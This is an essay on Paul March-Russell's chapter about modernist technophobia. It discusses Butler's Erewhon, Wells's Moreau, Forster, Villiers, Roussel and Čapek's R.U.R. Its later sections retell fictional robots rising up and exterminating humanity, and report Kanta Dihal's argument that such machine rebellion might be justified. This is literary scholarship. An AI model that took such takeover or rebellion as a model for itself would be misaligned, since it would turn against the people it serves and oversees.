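# Paul March-Russell's "Machines Like Us? Modernism and the Question of the Robot"

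## The chapter, its author and the book it belongs to

*Machines Like Us? Modernism and the Question of the Robot* is a chapter by the literary scholar Paul March-Russell (2020) in *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*, an essay collection from Oxford University Press. It is the seventh of sixteen chapters (pages 165–186) and the last in the half of the book that covers antiquity to modernity. March-Russell argues that modernist literature met the idea of machine intelligence with technophobia. In his account, writers such as E. M. Forster, Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, Raymond Roussel and Karel Čapek responded in different ways to two templates, Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) and H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896).

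Modernism usually means the experimental literature and art of roughly 1890 to 1940, such as James Joyce's novel *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* (1916), though March-Russell starts it earlier. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is a simple example of modernist-era technophobia. Its characters live in underground cells and die when the machine that keeps them alive breaks down. March-Russell connects technophobia with vitalism, the view that living things have something no mechanism can have. In the period's best-known version of vitalism, the French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed an *élan vital*, a life force that drives evolution.

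Everyday English mixes up several names for the artificial beings in these books. An android is an artificial being in human likeness, like Hadaly, the electrical woman in Villiers's novel *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886). "Robot" is Čapek's word for an artificial worker, from his play *R.U.R.* (1920). Brett Davidson explains in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* that it derives from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of synthetic living matter, not metal. A cyborg combines the living with the manufactured. The word is newer than any of the novels and plays in question. A reviewer in *Science Fiction Studies* (*Books in Review*, 2022) traces it to a 1960 essay by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline about adapting the human body to outer space. March-Russell applies it to an earlier work when he describes Wells's Beast Folk, the animals that Doctor Moreau cuts into human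 shape, as a form of cyborg life. He uses the word loosely, because the Beast Folk have no mechanical parts and Moreau manufactures only their form.

### March-Russell and his work

March-Russell has spent much of his career studying modernism and science fiction together. He was an honorary lecturer in comparative literature at the University of Kent when he became editor of *Foundation: The International Review of Science Fiction*. The university announced the appointment in *Science-fiction journal lands in SECL* (2013), describing the journal as the leading British title on science fiction and the second oldest academic journal devoted to it. His editorship began with issue 116, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Foundation*.

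He is now leaving that post. News of his departure came in the spring of 2025, according to Stratofanatic (2026), a blog whose author applied to succeed him. He still wrote the editorial for that year's autumn issue, according to the contents list of the Science Fiction Foundation's *Foundation 151* (2025), and in October 2026 a contributor's note in the online magazine Strange Horizons described him as "outgoing editor". The note also lists him as co-commissioning editor of Gold SF, an intersectional feminist imprint where he and Una McCormack choose the books. He co-founded the imprint, according to Goldsmiths' profile *Paul March-Russell*, and judged the Clarke Award, a British science fiction prize, in 2017 and 2018. His latest book, on J. G. Ballard's novel *Crash*, came out in 2024.

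Several of March-Russell's earlier pieces cover subjects related to the chapter. His publication list at Cardiff Metropolitan University includes a 2005 article on love, time and utopia in "The Machine Stops", a 2016 essay that discusses Roussel, and a contribution on modernism and the avant-garde to *The Cambridge History of Science Fiction* (2019). By 2020 he had therefore been writing about at least one of the chapter's main authors for fifteen years. According to Vector's *Futures Imperfect*, he also wrote about good examples of artists working with AI for the "Futures" issue of *Vector*, the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, so the technophobia in the chapter should not be taken as his own.

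### What he means by modernism

The chapter depends on an unusually broad idea of modernism, which March-Russell had worked out in his book *Modernism and Science Fiction* (2015) and restated in 2024 as guest editor of an issue of *Vector*. His editorial, *Vector 299/Modernisms*, begins with what he calls the standard model, a version of literary history in which modernism starts with Joseph Conrad, Henry James and W. B. Yeats, peaks after the First World War with T. S. Eliot, Joyce and Virginia Woolf, and then declines slowly until Samuel Beckett. Its hero is an austere, ironic artist who makes art for art's sake and keeps well away from popular entertainment.

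March-Russell thinks this story mostly repeats what Eliot and Ezra Pound said about themselves. He began to doubt it as a student, when he read Joyce's *Portrait* and realised that the American writer Alfred Bester had parodied a whole passage of it in the science fiction novel *The Stars My Destination*. This made the supposed divide between modernism and mass culture look "decidedly fishy" to him. Later scholarship gave him stronger evidence. He cites William Greenslade, who traced modernism to the anxieties of late Victorian society, and Peter McDonald, who found that the reading public modernists wanted already existed in the Victorian world of magazines, cheap reprints and new popular genres.

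One of March-Russell's complaints is that the critic Andreas Huyssen, in *After the Great Divide* (1986), never described Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) as science fiction. Huyssen discussed it as a modernist classic and made much of the burning of its android, Maria. March-Russell argues that this led Huyssen to miss both the German tradition of science fiction and the film's influence on later films such as *Blade Runner*. Ignoring the genre also made the film's treatment of the masses look simpler than March-Russell thinks it is.

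March-Russell is almost as critical of the people who rejected the standard model. In 2008 Douglas Mao and Rebecca Walkowitz summarized what they called the New Modernist Studies, which expanded the period to anywhere from the 1850s to the 1970s and extended the label to the Global South and mass media. March-Russell welcomes the energy but complains that almost anything could now count as modernist.

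March-Russell takes his account of modernism from the historian Roger Griffin, who sees it less as a style than as a search for meaning. In Griffin's view, modernisation dissolves religious belief and pulls people out of settled communities, and modernists look for a new order to replace the lost one. March-Russell argues that science fiction pursues this search too, by moving between the "poles of immanence and transcendence". Transcendence is the hope of getting beyond the body or the world as it is, while immanence is the idea that any meaning or power lies within the material world. Villiers's *Tomorrow's Eve* has both. A fictional Thomas Edison promises transcendence when he offers a lovesick friend an ideal woman, free of the failings of the living one he adores. But the ideal is an assembly of parts, because Edison has to make her from metal, electric current and recorded speech. Villiers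 then hints that a spirit has entered her all the same.

Adam Stock (2022) finds a religious root in this scheme, noting that March-Russell builds on a comparison between science fiction and Gnosticism, the ancient teaching that spirit lies trapped in matter and that knowledge can free it. Stock makes the point in *Modernism and Science Fiction*, the introduction to a group of journal essays that shares its title with the 2015 book. Fran Bigman, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, highlights the irony March-Russell sees in the genre. Its writers want to rise above human limits by mastering technology but also doubt this wish, often because they fear that technology could supplant humanity. That doubt is very close to the technophobia of the later chapter.

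If modernism is a response to secular and industrial life, *Erewhon* and *Moreau* both belong to its history. The standard model excludes them because *Erewhon* comes decades too soon and *Moreau* is a popular thriller of the kind that serious modernists supposedly ignored. The 2015 book opens with Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871), published one year before *Erewhon*. March-Russell starts there because, as Bigman reports his argument, in the 1870s the word "science" lost its old sense of any systematic knowledge, theology included, and took on its narrower secular one. The scientific romance developed in the decades that followed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Scientific Romance* uses that term for British science fiction before the end of the Second World War, and Wells is its central figure. March-Russell calls science fiction "para-modernist" rather than simply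 modernist, meaning that it runs alongside modernism and the two exchange ideas.

The critic Phillip Wegner put Wells in an early realist phase of science fiction and dated the genre's first modernist moment to successors such as Aldous Huxley and Yevgeny Zamyatin. March-Russell sides with Andrew Milner, who objected that Wegner never explains why Wells is a realist and the next generation modernist. The disagreement matters for the chapter because any influence of Wells on Čapek would run from a realist to a modernist under Wegner's scheme, while March-Russell sees no such divide between them.

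March-Russell's approach has two problems. The first is that Griffin's idea of modernism is so broad that a conventional realist novel about lost faith might qualify, which is close to the fault he himself finds in Mao and Walkowitz. The term "para-modernist" helps a little, but how close to modernism a book must be to count is a matter of judgment. The second problem is chronology. *Tomorrow's Eve* appeared ten years before *Moreau*, and Villiers died in 1889, so he cannot have been responding to Wells in the ordinary sense. Either Villiers was responding only to Butler, or a "template" is a type of story that a writer can share without having read the book that best represents it. The second reading is more generous, and it makes the thesis a claim more about resemblance than about influence.

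March-Russell had already discussed Villiers and Roussel in his 2015 book, as examples of how writers eroticized new machines, usually by merging them with women. One of Roussel's female characters has metal lungs. Bigman praised March-Russell for including the two Frenchmen but wanted more about French science fiction and more comparison with writing in English. The 2020 chapter sets both men beside Butler, Wells and Forster, which looks like an attempt at that comparison.

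### The book

Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon edited *AI Narratives*, which grew out of a project of the same name. Britain's academy of sciences, the Royal Society, ran the project jointly with a Cambridge research institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The book's acknowledgements describe four workshops in 2017 and 2018 on how people portray AI, what effect the portrayals have, and what the history of other new technologies can teach (Cave, Dihal and Dillon 2020). The first took place on 16 May 2017 at Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college. The Centre's report, *ai narratives workshop 1*, lists twelve speakers, including eight who later wrote for the book, but not March-Russell.

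The book's origin partly explains its purpose. Its editors hold that stories about intelligent machines influence how people build and judge real ones, so for them a chapter on novels and plays from before the computer had practical as well as historical value. They also needed a definition of AI broad enough to include such early works. They chose "any machine that is imagined as intelligent", as quoted by Leah Henrickson (2020), who reviewed the collection for historians. This covers automata, androids, robots and cyborgs, and it allows the book to open with the self-steering ships in Homer's *Odyssey*. March-Russell's material is hard to fit even into this definition. The Beast Folk and Čapek's robots think, but both are flesh, so they count as machines only if the word means anything that somebody has made for a purpose.

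Part I has seven chapters in roughly chronological order. The first six cover Homer, the Latin Middle Ages, the legend that the medieval philosopher Albertus Magnus built a talking android, the artificial servants of the Renaissance, the speaking automata of the eighteenth century, and Victorian ideas about whether a machine could be creative. March-Russell's chapter is the last, and it deals with technophobia, a theme that the publisher's description of *AI narratives* (2020) singles out for this half of the book. Part II has nine chapters arranged by topic, including cyberpunk, sex robots and mind uploading.

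According to Henrickson, the editors limited the collection to the English-speaking West. March-Russell's chapter does not fit that limit well. His abstract names twelve thinkers and writers, from the philosopher Edmund Husserl to Čapek, and only Butler, Wells and Forster wrote chiefly in English. The rest are French, German-speaking or Czech. His range is still European, though, and in the *Vector* editorial he concedes a similar gap in his 2015 book, which left out the Global South apart from two Argentinian authors. Cave and Dihal covered visions of intelligent machines from around the world in a second collection, *Imagining AI* (2023). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that it came out of a further project, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and whose funders included DeepMind's ethics group.

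## Why modernist writers feared thinking machines, according to March-Russell

March-Russell starts his chapter on robots with Edmund Husserl's lecture *Philosophy and the Crisis of European Man*, which hardly mentions machines. Husserl, the philosopher who founded phenomenology, gave the lecture in Vienna on 10 May 1935. He was speaking abroad because Germany denied him, as a Jew, any public platform, as David Carr (2003) notes in *Publication History*. This account draws the outline of March-Russell's argument from his abstract and a few passages quoted by others, and the detail from the works he names.

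### Husserl's complaint

Husserl thought that Europe was sick, and that scholars had failed to develop a medicine for nations, as doctors had for bodies, because they had tried to copy natural science. Physicists and chemists treat what people see and feel as mere appearance and look for exact laws behind it. Scholars who apply this method to people treat the mind, or "spirit" in the English translation, as an attachment to the body that chemistry will one day explain.

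Husserl objected that the method leaves out the person who uses it, "the working subject". He argued that people do science together, for reasons, in an everyday world they share, so explaining science itself by the laws of nature is circular. In his view, even Einstein had only changed the formulas and had not addressed the space and time in which people actually live.

March-Russell takes from Husserl's lecture a tension between a "vitalistic conception" of the human and "the apparent sterility of machine technology". Husserl does not extend his argument from science to robots, but the connection is easy to reconstruct. If scientists already describe the mind as a mechanism with no subject inside, a thinking machine would be a physical example of what they describe. It would reason correctly without having a life in which the answers mattered, which would suggest that the forgotten subject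 had never been needed.

"Vitalistic" is an awkward word for Husserl, though. Bergson's life force runs through every plant and animal, while Husserl tells his audience that by "live" he means "purposeful living", the kind that creates a culture, and not life in a physiological sense. He blamed "objectivism", the belief that the objective world is all there is, rather than machines or reason. He called mathematical science a triumph of the human spirit, and his cure was more reason of a better kind. The lecture also came fifteen years after *R.U.R.*, so it can only be a late statement of a worry novelists had already put into stories.

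March-Russell places Husserl beside five other figures. Gustave Le Bon wrote about the psychology of crowds, and Georg Simmel about the mental strain of city life. Albert Robida drew comic pictures of the future, and Émile Zola ended a novel with a driverless train full of soldiers. The critic Walter Benjamin is the hardest of the five to describe as fearful. In the mid-1930s he argued that photography and film destroy the "aura" of a work of art, the authority it has because it exists in only one place. This sounds like Husserl's kind of loss, but Benjamin also thought that film set people free. He wrote that it blew apart the "prison-world" of ordinary space with "the dynamite of the tenth of a second" (quoted by Nicholas Daly in *Modernism and Technology*).

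### The two templates

The hero of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range into a country that has banned advanced machinery, where the authorities confiscate his watch. He later translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that led to the ban. Butler says in a preface that the novel began with a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he wrote in a remote district of New Zealand and signed "Cellarius".

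The treatise's author, an Erewhonian professor, begins with the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. Anyone who saw it then, and knew no science, would have been sure that it could never produce a conscious being, yet it did. So the lack of consciousness in today's machines doesn't prove that future machines will lack it. The professor adds that nobody knows where consciousness begins, since even a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light with a sort of low cunning.

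He then points out that animals and plants took millions of years to develop, while machines have made most of their progress in a few centuries. He answers the objection that machines cannot breed by noting that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People play the bee's role for machines. They also carry out natural selection by copying the engines that work best and scrapping the rest, and owners who refuse to do this lose out to those who do. The professor fears that man may eventually live on the machines as a parasite, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid", so he proposes destroying them while people still can. After a civil war, the Erewhonians get rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle by bargaining.

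People make each improvement to machines because it suits them, and together the improvements put humanity in second place, even if no machine hates anybody. The reasoning also works only if vitalism is false. If dead matter has already produced minds without a special life force, nothing stops it from doing so again in brass and iron. The story may suit March-Russell's purpose so well because readers who are losing faith in vitalism can't dismiss the professor as a vitalist could.

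Butler himself did not oppose machines. He gives a second Erewhonian writer the opposite theory, that tools are limbs people keep outside their bodies, which makes man a "machinate mammal". Butler records that he had written another article from this "different point of view", and that it eventually led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*. The website Critical Posthumanism counts *Erewhon* among the Victorian novels that anticipate later doubts about whether humans were ever separate from their technology. March-Russell rightly calls Butler's treatment satirical, so one of March-Russell's two models for the fear of machines is partly a joke.

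Wells is much grimmer. In *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, a castaway called Prendick meets Moreau, a surgeon who left England after a scandal over his experiments on live animals. Moreau cuts and grafts beasts until they can stand and speak, and uses hypnotic suggestion to replace their instincts. These Beast Folk chant a Law that forbids them to go on all fours. A half-finished puma kills Moreau, and over the following months the others lose their speech and go back to walking on four legs. Prendick gets home to London but cannot stop seeing animals in the faces of the people he passes.

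The word "cyborg" is loose, but it highlights that the Beast Folk and Butler's engines are both manufactured minds. Butler's professor worries that a made thing will rise to the human level, whereas Prendick comes home suspecting that people are made things too, animals held upright by training and prohibitions that can fail.

### Forster, Villiers and Roussel

March-Russell does not match his four modernist cases, which include *R.U.R.*, to either template in his abstract. Any match is therefore an inference, though the evidence is good for Forster. He borrowed a copy of *Erewhon* while working as a private tutor in Germany, a few years before he wrote his story, and later named the book in a talk as an influence.

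In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), every underground cell contains a Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press for every need. The heroine, Vashti, kisses it in secret. Her son Kuno, who has climbed to the surface without permission, tells her that people exist only as "blood corpuscles" in the Machine's arteries and that it would let them die if it could work without them. Butler's professor had also compared crowds in city streets to corpuscles, and Kuno's complaint closely resembles the professor's picture of humans as parasites. Forster takes the professor's forecast further. His characters no longer keep the machinery going by intelligent choice. Each knows a small part of the system and nobody understands the whole, so nobody can repair the apparatus that repairs everything else when it breaks down.

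It is much less clear whether the Machine thinks. Kuno says that it "develops — but not on our lines", but Forster never shows it thinking or wanting anything, and the worst it does is fail. Human intelligence is what declines in the story. This makes the story a weaker example of fear of *machine* intelligence than March-Russell's thesis seems to need, and a stronger example of vitalism. The video screen conveys a general idea of a person but loses what Forster calls the "imponderable bloom", which "a discredited philosophy" had declared the essence of human contact. When Kuno reaches the earth's surface, he sees the hills of Wessex as living bodies, with turf for skin and muscles moving underneath. He and his mother die touching each other, in a society where people had given up touch, and they weep above all for "the sin against the body".

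Forster admitted that he was answering Wells's optimistic visions of the future, as Emelie Jonsson notes, so his target is more likely to be *A Modern Utopia* (1905), with its efficient world state, than *Moreau*. His story still has a parallel with the Beast Folk, whether or not Forster intended it. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong, and Vashti takes the hair on Kuno's lip as a sign that he is "reverting to some savage type". Forster treats the return of the animal, which is the final horror in *Moreau*, as the only hope anyone has.

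March-Russell took the title of his early article on the story, *Imagine if you can* (2005), from its opening words, and he quotes them again at the start of a later essay, *When the Machine Stops*. There he points out that the more tasks people hand over to the Machine, the less time they have. Vashti grants her son five minutes, lectures for ten, and returns from three minutes of privacy to a room full of bells and questions. He also traces how readings of the story have changed. Viewers of a 1966 BBC version could see a comment on screens, theorists in the 1990s saw the World Wide Web, and people during the Covid pandemic saw a story about lockdown.

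Villiers's *Tomorrow's Eve* is harder to read as an expression of fear. Edison's friend Lord Ewald adores the body of the singer Alicia Clary but despises her mind. Edison builds him Hadaly, an android with the same body and golden phonographs inside her that play words by great writers. Edison argues that lovers talk in formulas anyway, and that Ewald will hear in Hadaly's answers whatever depth he brings to them. One evening in Edison's park, Ewald mistakes Hadaly for Alicia, finds her unexpectedly tender and thoughtful, and is ashamed of having wanted a machine. She then tells him who she is. Ewald and Hadaly sail for Europe with Alicia also on board. The ship burns, and Ewald telegraphs Edison that he mourns only for Hadaly.

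Villiers reserves his contempt for the living woman, so this is closer to misogyny than to technophobia. Vitalism returns with Sowana, the spirit inside the android, which belongs to a woman in a trance. Villiers seems unwilling to let a machine be so moving by itself. Elise Bikker (2024), in *Less and More*, an article about a later French android in a novel by Gaston Leroux, traces a shift in such stories from mechanical motion to thought as what defines a human being. Hadaly fits that pattern, since Edison explains her joints and balance at great length and the only thing he can't account for is who is thinking.

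Roussel shows even less alarm. Besides the woman with metal lungs, he invented one whose hair makes music with electric sparks, as Bigman mentions in Strange Horizons. In his novel *Locus Solus* (1914), a scientist treats corpses with two substances, one of them called vitalium, and they repeatedly act out the most important minutes of their lives. That looks like a joke at the expense of vitalism, since the life force is now a metal rod. But Roussel describes it all in the same flat, exact tone and leaves the reader to supply any horror.

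### The mind nobody has described

March-Russell returns to Hadaly in his conclusion. In a passage that Henrickson quotes, he calls machine consciousness apart from the human gaze, "an often white, male gaze", still "mysterious and unexplored". This changes his earlier argument, because in nearly all these books somebody else reports on the artificial being. Prendick describes the Beast Folk, and Edison lectures on Hadaly while she stands by. She pleads for herself in the park, but Villiers leaves open whether the words are hers, the phonographs' or Sowana's. Readers therefore learn about the observer, and these writers largely feared their own projection.

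A human author may not be able to do any better. Butler's professor says that a machine's mental state would be so foreign to people that their own experience could not help them conceive of it. If he is right, the subject is unexplored because no one can explore it. With the words "white" and "male", March-Russell points to a more practical problem, because a woman looking at Hadaly, or a writer from outside Europe, could at least notice what Edison and Ewald miss.

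The same words, on the chapter's last page, also give readers reason to distrust its starting point on the first page, whether or not March-Russell makes the connection himself. *Even the Papuan is a Man and not a Beast (2011)* discusses the charge that Husserl's lecture is Eurocentric. Husserl counts the United States as part of spiritual Europe but leaves out the "Gypsies" who actually live in Europe, and he uses "the Papuan" as his example of the lowest level of human reason. The "human" that March-Russell draws from this lecture and contrasts with the machine is therefore much narrower than humanity.

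### Is "technophobia" the right word?

In February 1909, nine months before Forster's story appeared, the Italian poet F. T. Marinetti published the founding manifesto of Futurism, which declared a racing car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue. In his novel *Mafarka the Futurist*, from about the same time, the hero builds a winged mechanical son and is delighted with it. The Futurists were modernists by anyone's definition. Daly lists several links between modernism and technology, one of which is that artists sometimes deliberately modelled their work on the machine world.

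According to Strange Horizons, March-Russell's 2015 book found "both celebratory and queasy" mixtures of human and machine in the scientific romance and the avant-garde, and it discussed the Swiss-born poet Blaise Cendrars, whom Bigman calls "technophilic". The abstract of "Machines Like Us?", from five years later, includes only the queasy side.

Other scholars use milder words. *Robots* (2023), a chapter in *The Edinburgh Companion to Modernism and Technology*, has "anxious technophilia" in its subtitle, meaning a love of machines mixed with anxiety. It links the anxiety largely to sex and gender, particularly to a French fear, during and after the First World War, that modern life was erasing the difference between men and women. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, from a book on artificial women, finds a "fundamental ambivalence" in late nineteenth-century stories about labour-saving machines.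 People were always short of servants, so they had good reasons to keep hoping such machines would work. In one story, two automatons run wild and smash a stained-glass door, and the family sends them back to the factory "for improvements".

March-Russell could reasonably reply that his subject is machine *intelligence*, and that a poet could love racing cars and still dread a machine that thinks. Most of Daly's evidence concerns film, photography and the telephone, so it does not bear on his claim. But *Mafarka* does, and so does *Tomorrow's Eve*, one of March-Russell's own examples. Of the three writers discussed here, only Forster is plainly afraid, and he fears dependence most. "Technophobia" describes one strong current in the period, but "anxious technophilia" fits the two Frenchmen better. To show that the fear was typical of modernism, March-Russell would also have to find it among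 writers who loved machines, and his abstract names no Futurists.

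## Čapek's R.U.R. and the competing readings of its robots

Čapek is the last of the four modernists in March-Russell's abstract, and the only one who wrote about robots by that name. He published *R.U.R.* in 1920. The Czech National Theatre in Prague planned to stage it first but had to postpone by 27 days, and an amateur company in Hradec Králové ignored instructions to wait and gave the premiere in January 1921. The company received a heavy fine, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*.

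For decades most English readers knew the play only through Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's translation of 1922–23, which dropped Damon, the main leader of the robot revolt, and cut the ending. Jonathan Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, calls their changes unacceptable and praises Claudia Novack-Jones's translation of 1990. The newest translation, by Štěpán Šimek, came out in *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life* (2024) with twenty essays, mostly by scientists. Charlotte Sleigh's review of the book (2024) calls the translation a revelation and the essays uneven.

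### The story

Even Selver and Playfair's text, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), keeps the outline of the story. Old Rossum, a physiologist, goes to an island to study sea life and discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry. He wants to prove that God is unnecessary, so he tries to copy a man down to the last organ. After ten years he has a creature that lives for three days. His nephew, Young Rossum, is an engineer who thinks it absurd to spend ten years making a man. He leaves out everything a worker doesn't need, such as feeling happy or playing the piano, and manufactures the rest. The factory mixes paste for a thousand robots in each trough and spins their nerves and veins in a mill.

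Helena Glory arrives on behalf of the Humanity League, which wants to free the robots. She mistakes the robot typist Sulla for a woman, then mistakes the managers for robots and offers them her help. Harry Domin, the general manager, proposes to have Sulla cut open to prove she is a robot, and Sulla doesn't object. Domin promises Helena that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing and nobody will have to work. "Everybody will live only to perfect himself," he says. Alquist, the builder, replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". By the end of the act Helena and Domin are engaged.

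Ten years later, American workmen have risen up and smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the workmen, and governments have bought robot armies. Women have stopped having children. Helena has secretly persuaded Dr. Gall, the chief physiologist, to make a few hundred robots more human, in the hope that they will hate people less. One of them, Radius, smashes some statues and tells her that he wants to be "master over people". She saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots, and then burns old Rossum's formula to end robot production.

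The revolt reaches the island the same day. The managers agree to trade the formula for their lives, and only then learn that it has been burned. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because "He works with his hands like the Robots." A year later Alquist is the only human left on earth. The robots are wearing out and cannot make more of themselves, and Alquist cannot rediscover the formula. Then he hears laughter from two young robots, Primus and another Helena, whom Gall had modelled on Domin's wife. Alquist threatens to dissect one of them, each offers to die in the other's place, and he lets them go.

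### The word "robot"

Bolton questions the usual account that "robot" comes from *robota*. In 1933 Čapek recalled telling his brother Josef, a painter, that he had thought of calling his artificial workers *labori* but found the name bookish. Josef, with a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them robots. Bolton guesses that Josef replaced the Latin root with a Slavic one that covers both work and slavery, and that *robota* is a close relative of "robot" but not necessarily its source.

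*Robota* could mean any drudgery, but also the days of labour that serfs owed their lord until the Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions of 1848. Serfs had other days for themselves, but Čapek's robots have none, and Domin remarks that they would work through noon if nobody blew the whistle. Čapek had unfree labour on his mind. Six months before the play came out, he reviewed Jindřich Fleischner's book in praise of creative work, and his summary described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary.

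### Rossum between Moreau and Erewhon

The two Rossums suggest one way of matching the play to March-Russell's templates, *Erewhon* and *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, though this is inference.

Like Wells's Moreau, Old Rossum experiments with flesh on an island and produces monsters. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* compares him to Frankenstein and Moreau as a man who wanted to usurp the role of God. It also says that one of his creatures killed him, which would make the parallel with Moreau almost exact, but in Selver and Playfair's version Domin says only that "they found him dead in the laboratory".

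Young Rossum's factory is closer to Butler. Busman, the business manager, explains that every manufacturer must buy robots or "go pop like chestnuts", the same competitive pressure that Butler's professor describes. The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite, much as the professor did. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* sees another debt to *Erewhon* in the robots' collective reproduction. Robots do most of the work of making robots, so the fight over the formula is in effect a fight over their DNA. Helena's fire also recalls the Erewhonians' destruction of their machinery, though she lights it too late.

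Čapek also reverses both models. Butler's machines overtake people without ill will, whereas Radius hates his makers. Wells's Beast Folk lose their speech and revert to animals, while Primus and Helena learn to love. If Čapek is responding to Butler and Wells, he partly disagrees with them, which March-Russell's word "variously" allows for.

In *R.U.R. v Londýně* (1923), a note in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny*, Jan Stránský quoted London critics who compared Čapek with Wells. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Čapek, Karel* describes Čapek's science fiction novels as scientific romances in Wells's manner. Čapek's link with Butler rests on resemblance.

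A conversation in the second act best supports March-Russell's larger claim about technophobia. Alquist asks whether the prayer book of Nana, Helena's old servant, has prayers against thunderstorms, illness and progress. It has none against progress, so he has made up his own, which asks God to "deliver us from the Robots". But the prayer begins by thanking God for toil, so Alquist fears idleness at least as much as he fears robots.

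Whether *R.U.R.* is a modernist work is also open to question. *Robots*, the chapter on gendered machines in *The Edinburgh Companion to Modernism and Technology* (2023), edited by Alex Goody and Ian Whittington, states that the play did not come out of any modernist movement or sensibility. March-Russell can include it because he defines modernism as a search for meaning after the loss of faith. The play fits that definition well, since old Rossum sets out to make God redundant and Alquist prays without being sure he believes.

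### Slaves, serfs and strikebreakers

In *Enslaved Minds*, the chapter after March-Russell's in the same book, Kanta Dihal takes almost the opposite view. She uses *R.U.R.* to argue that intelligent machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. She concludes, in a sentence Henrickson quotes, that the story of an AI uprising "is not about the technology itself" but reflects much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools. If she is right, "technophobia" is the wrong word for the fear in these stories.

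Much in the play supports her. When Helena says that a town council at home "engaged" robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her: "Robots are bought and sold." In the second act, when he thinks the revolt has failed, he plans a factory in every country to make robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another and never unite again. On his last day he admits that he wanted to turn mankind into an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". Šimek translates the phrase as "mechanical serfs", which is milder and closer to *robota*.

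The robots of the first act are hard to see as slaves because they don't seem to mind how they are treated. Sulla would let Marius, another robot, take her to the dissecting room, and Domin says that robots have less interest in life than grass. A slave has wishes for the owner to override. If robots have none, Helena created the victims herself when she asked Gall to change them. But even in the first act, robots sometimes drop everything and gnash their teeth. The managers consider this a fault and call it Robot's Cramp, while Helena thinks it is the soul. Gall made his first changes about seven years later, so the robots had something like defiance before he changed them.

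Dihal's word "justified" is harder to defend, because these rebels exterminate humanity, including people who never owned a robot. When Alquist asks why, Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Radius had read history himself, because Helena had put him in charge of the library. This strengthens Dihal's point about older accounts, since Radius learned domination from his human masters, but it also makes it hard to see the robots as heroes of liberation. They go on to run nine million spindles day and night, though they have no room left for what they produce.

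The robots are also workers in a more modern sense. Tobias Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, calls *R.U.R.* a play about workers' revolution and traces how the robot became a symbol of technological unemployment by the 1930s. Both ideas are already in Čapek's play, where the manifesto addresses the robots of the world in the style of Marx and Engels, and Alquist warns in the first act that every worker on earth will lose his job.

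In between, the robots put down the American workmen, so they act as strikebreakers before they rebel. Mill owners had used a machine this way in the 1830s, when they installed the self-acting spinning mule, nicknamed the "Iron Man", to stop strikes by cotton spinners. Jim Endersby (2022) calls it the first robot in British factories. Čapek's robots are at different times the employer's weapon, as an unemployed spinner would see them, and the employer's victim, as Dihal sees them.

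### The sexless throng

*Robots* treats sex as more central to the disaster than labour. The factory makes male and female models only because customers expect them. Domin says of the female models, "There's a certain demand for them", as servants, saleswomen and stenographers. The robots themselves have no desire and cannot reproduce. Their existence as a "sexless throng" mysteriously makes humans infertile too, which characters in the play see as punishment for meddling with nature.

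The best passage for this reading comes when Nana spells out the newspaper and Helena finds that the past week has again brought no births anywhere. "That's a punishment," Nana repeats. The gender reading accounts for this infertility, which begins before any robot leads a revolt and which the slavery reading leaves aside. But Nana is a pious woman who hates robots, and Gall's theory is that people are dying out because robots have made them superfluous. He only toys with the idea that nature has taken offence. *Go to Hell, Robots!*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the robotics researcher Hemma Philamore raises a present-day version of the problem in her essay in the Šimek volume, asking whether people might "automate away the human need to reproduce".

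The men's treatment of Helena also fits this reading. All six managers fall in love with her on sight. When they vote on selling the formula, Domin asks each of the men but not Helena, his wife, and when she protests he tells her, "No, child." She has already burned the formula, mainly because children had stopped being born. The translator may be responsible for some of the courtship's tone, since Sleigh says that Šimek plays down the romantic conquest. By the factory's standards, the robot Helena is a failure, beautiful but, in Gall's words, "No good for work".

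### What Čapek said he meant

Čapek explained the play to the London *Saturday Review* in 1923, after it had reached England. John Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him as saying, "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Čapek called this the comedy of science. Old Rossum stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and young Rossum for the modern scientist, who has no interest in metaphysics and experiments in order to manufacture. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, Čapek also told his critics that people had interested him more than robots.

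By 1935 Čapek was annoyed by the popularity of metal robots and by a Moscow film he had read about, in which they trample the world. He replied in a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He rejected "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people, or that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, which he considered an insult to life. His own robots came from chemistry, and he had imagined, with "the metaphysical humility of a spiritualist", a new substance in which life could have developed if it had taken another path. He wrote that he had meant to protest against the "mechanical superstition of our times", and that he could at least claim the honour of having lost.

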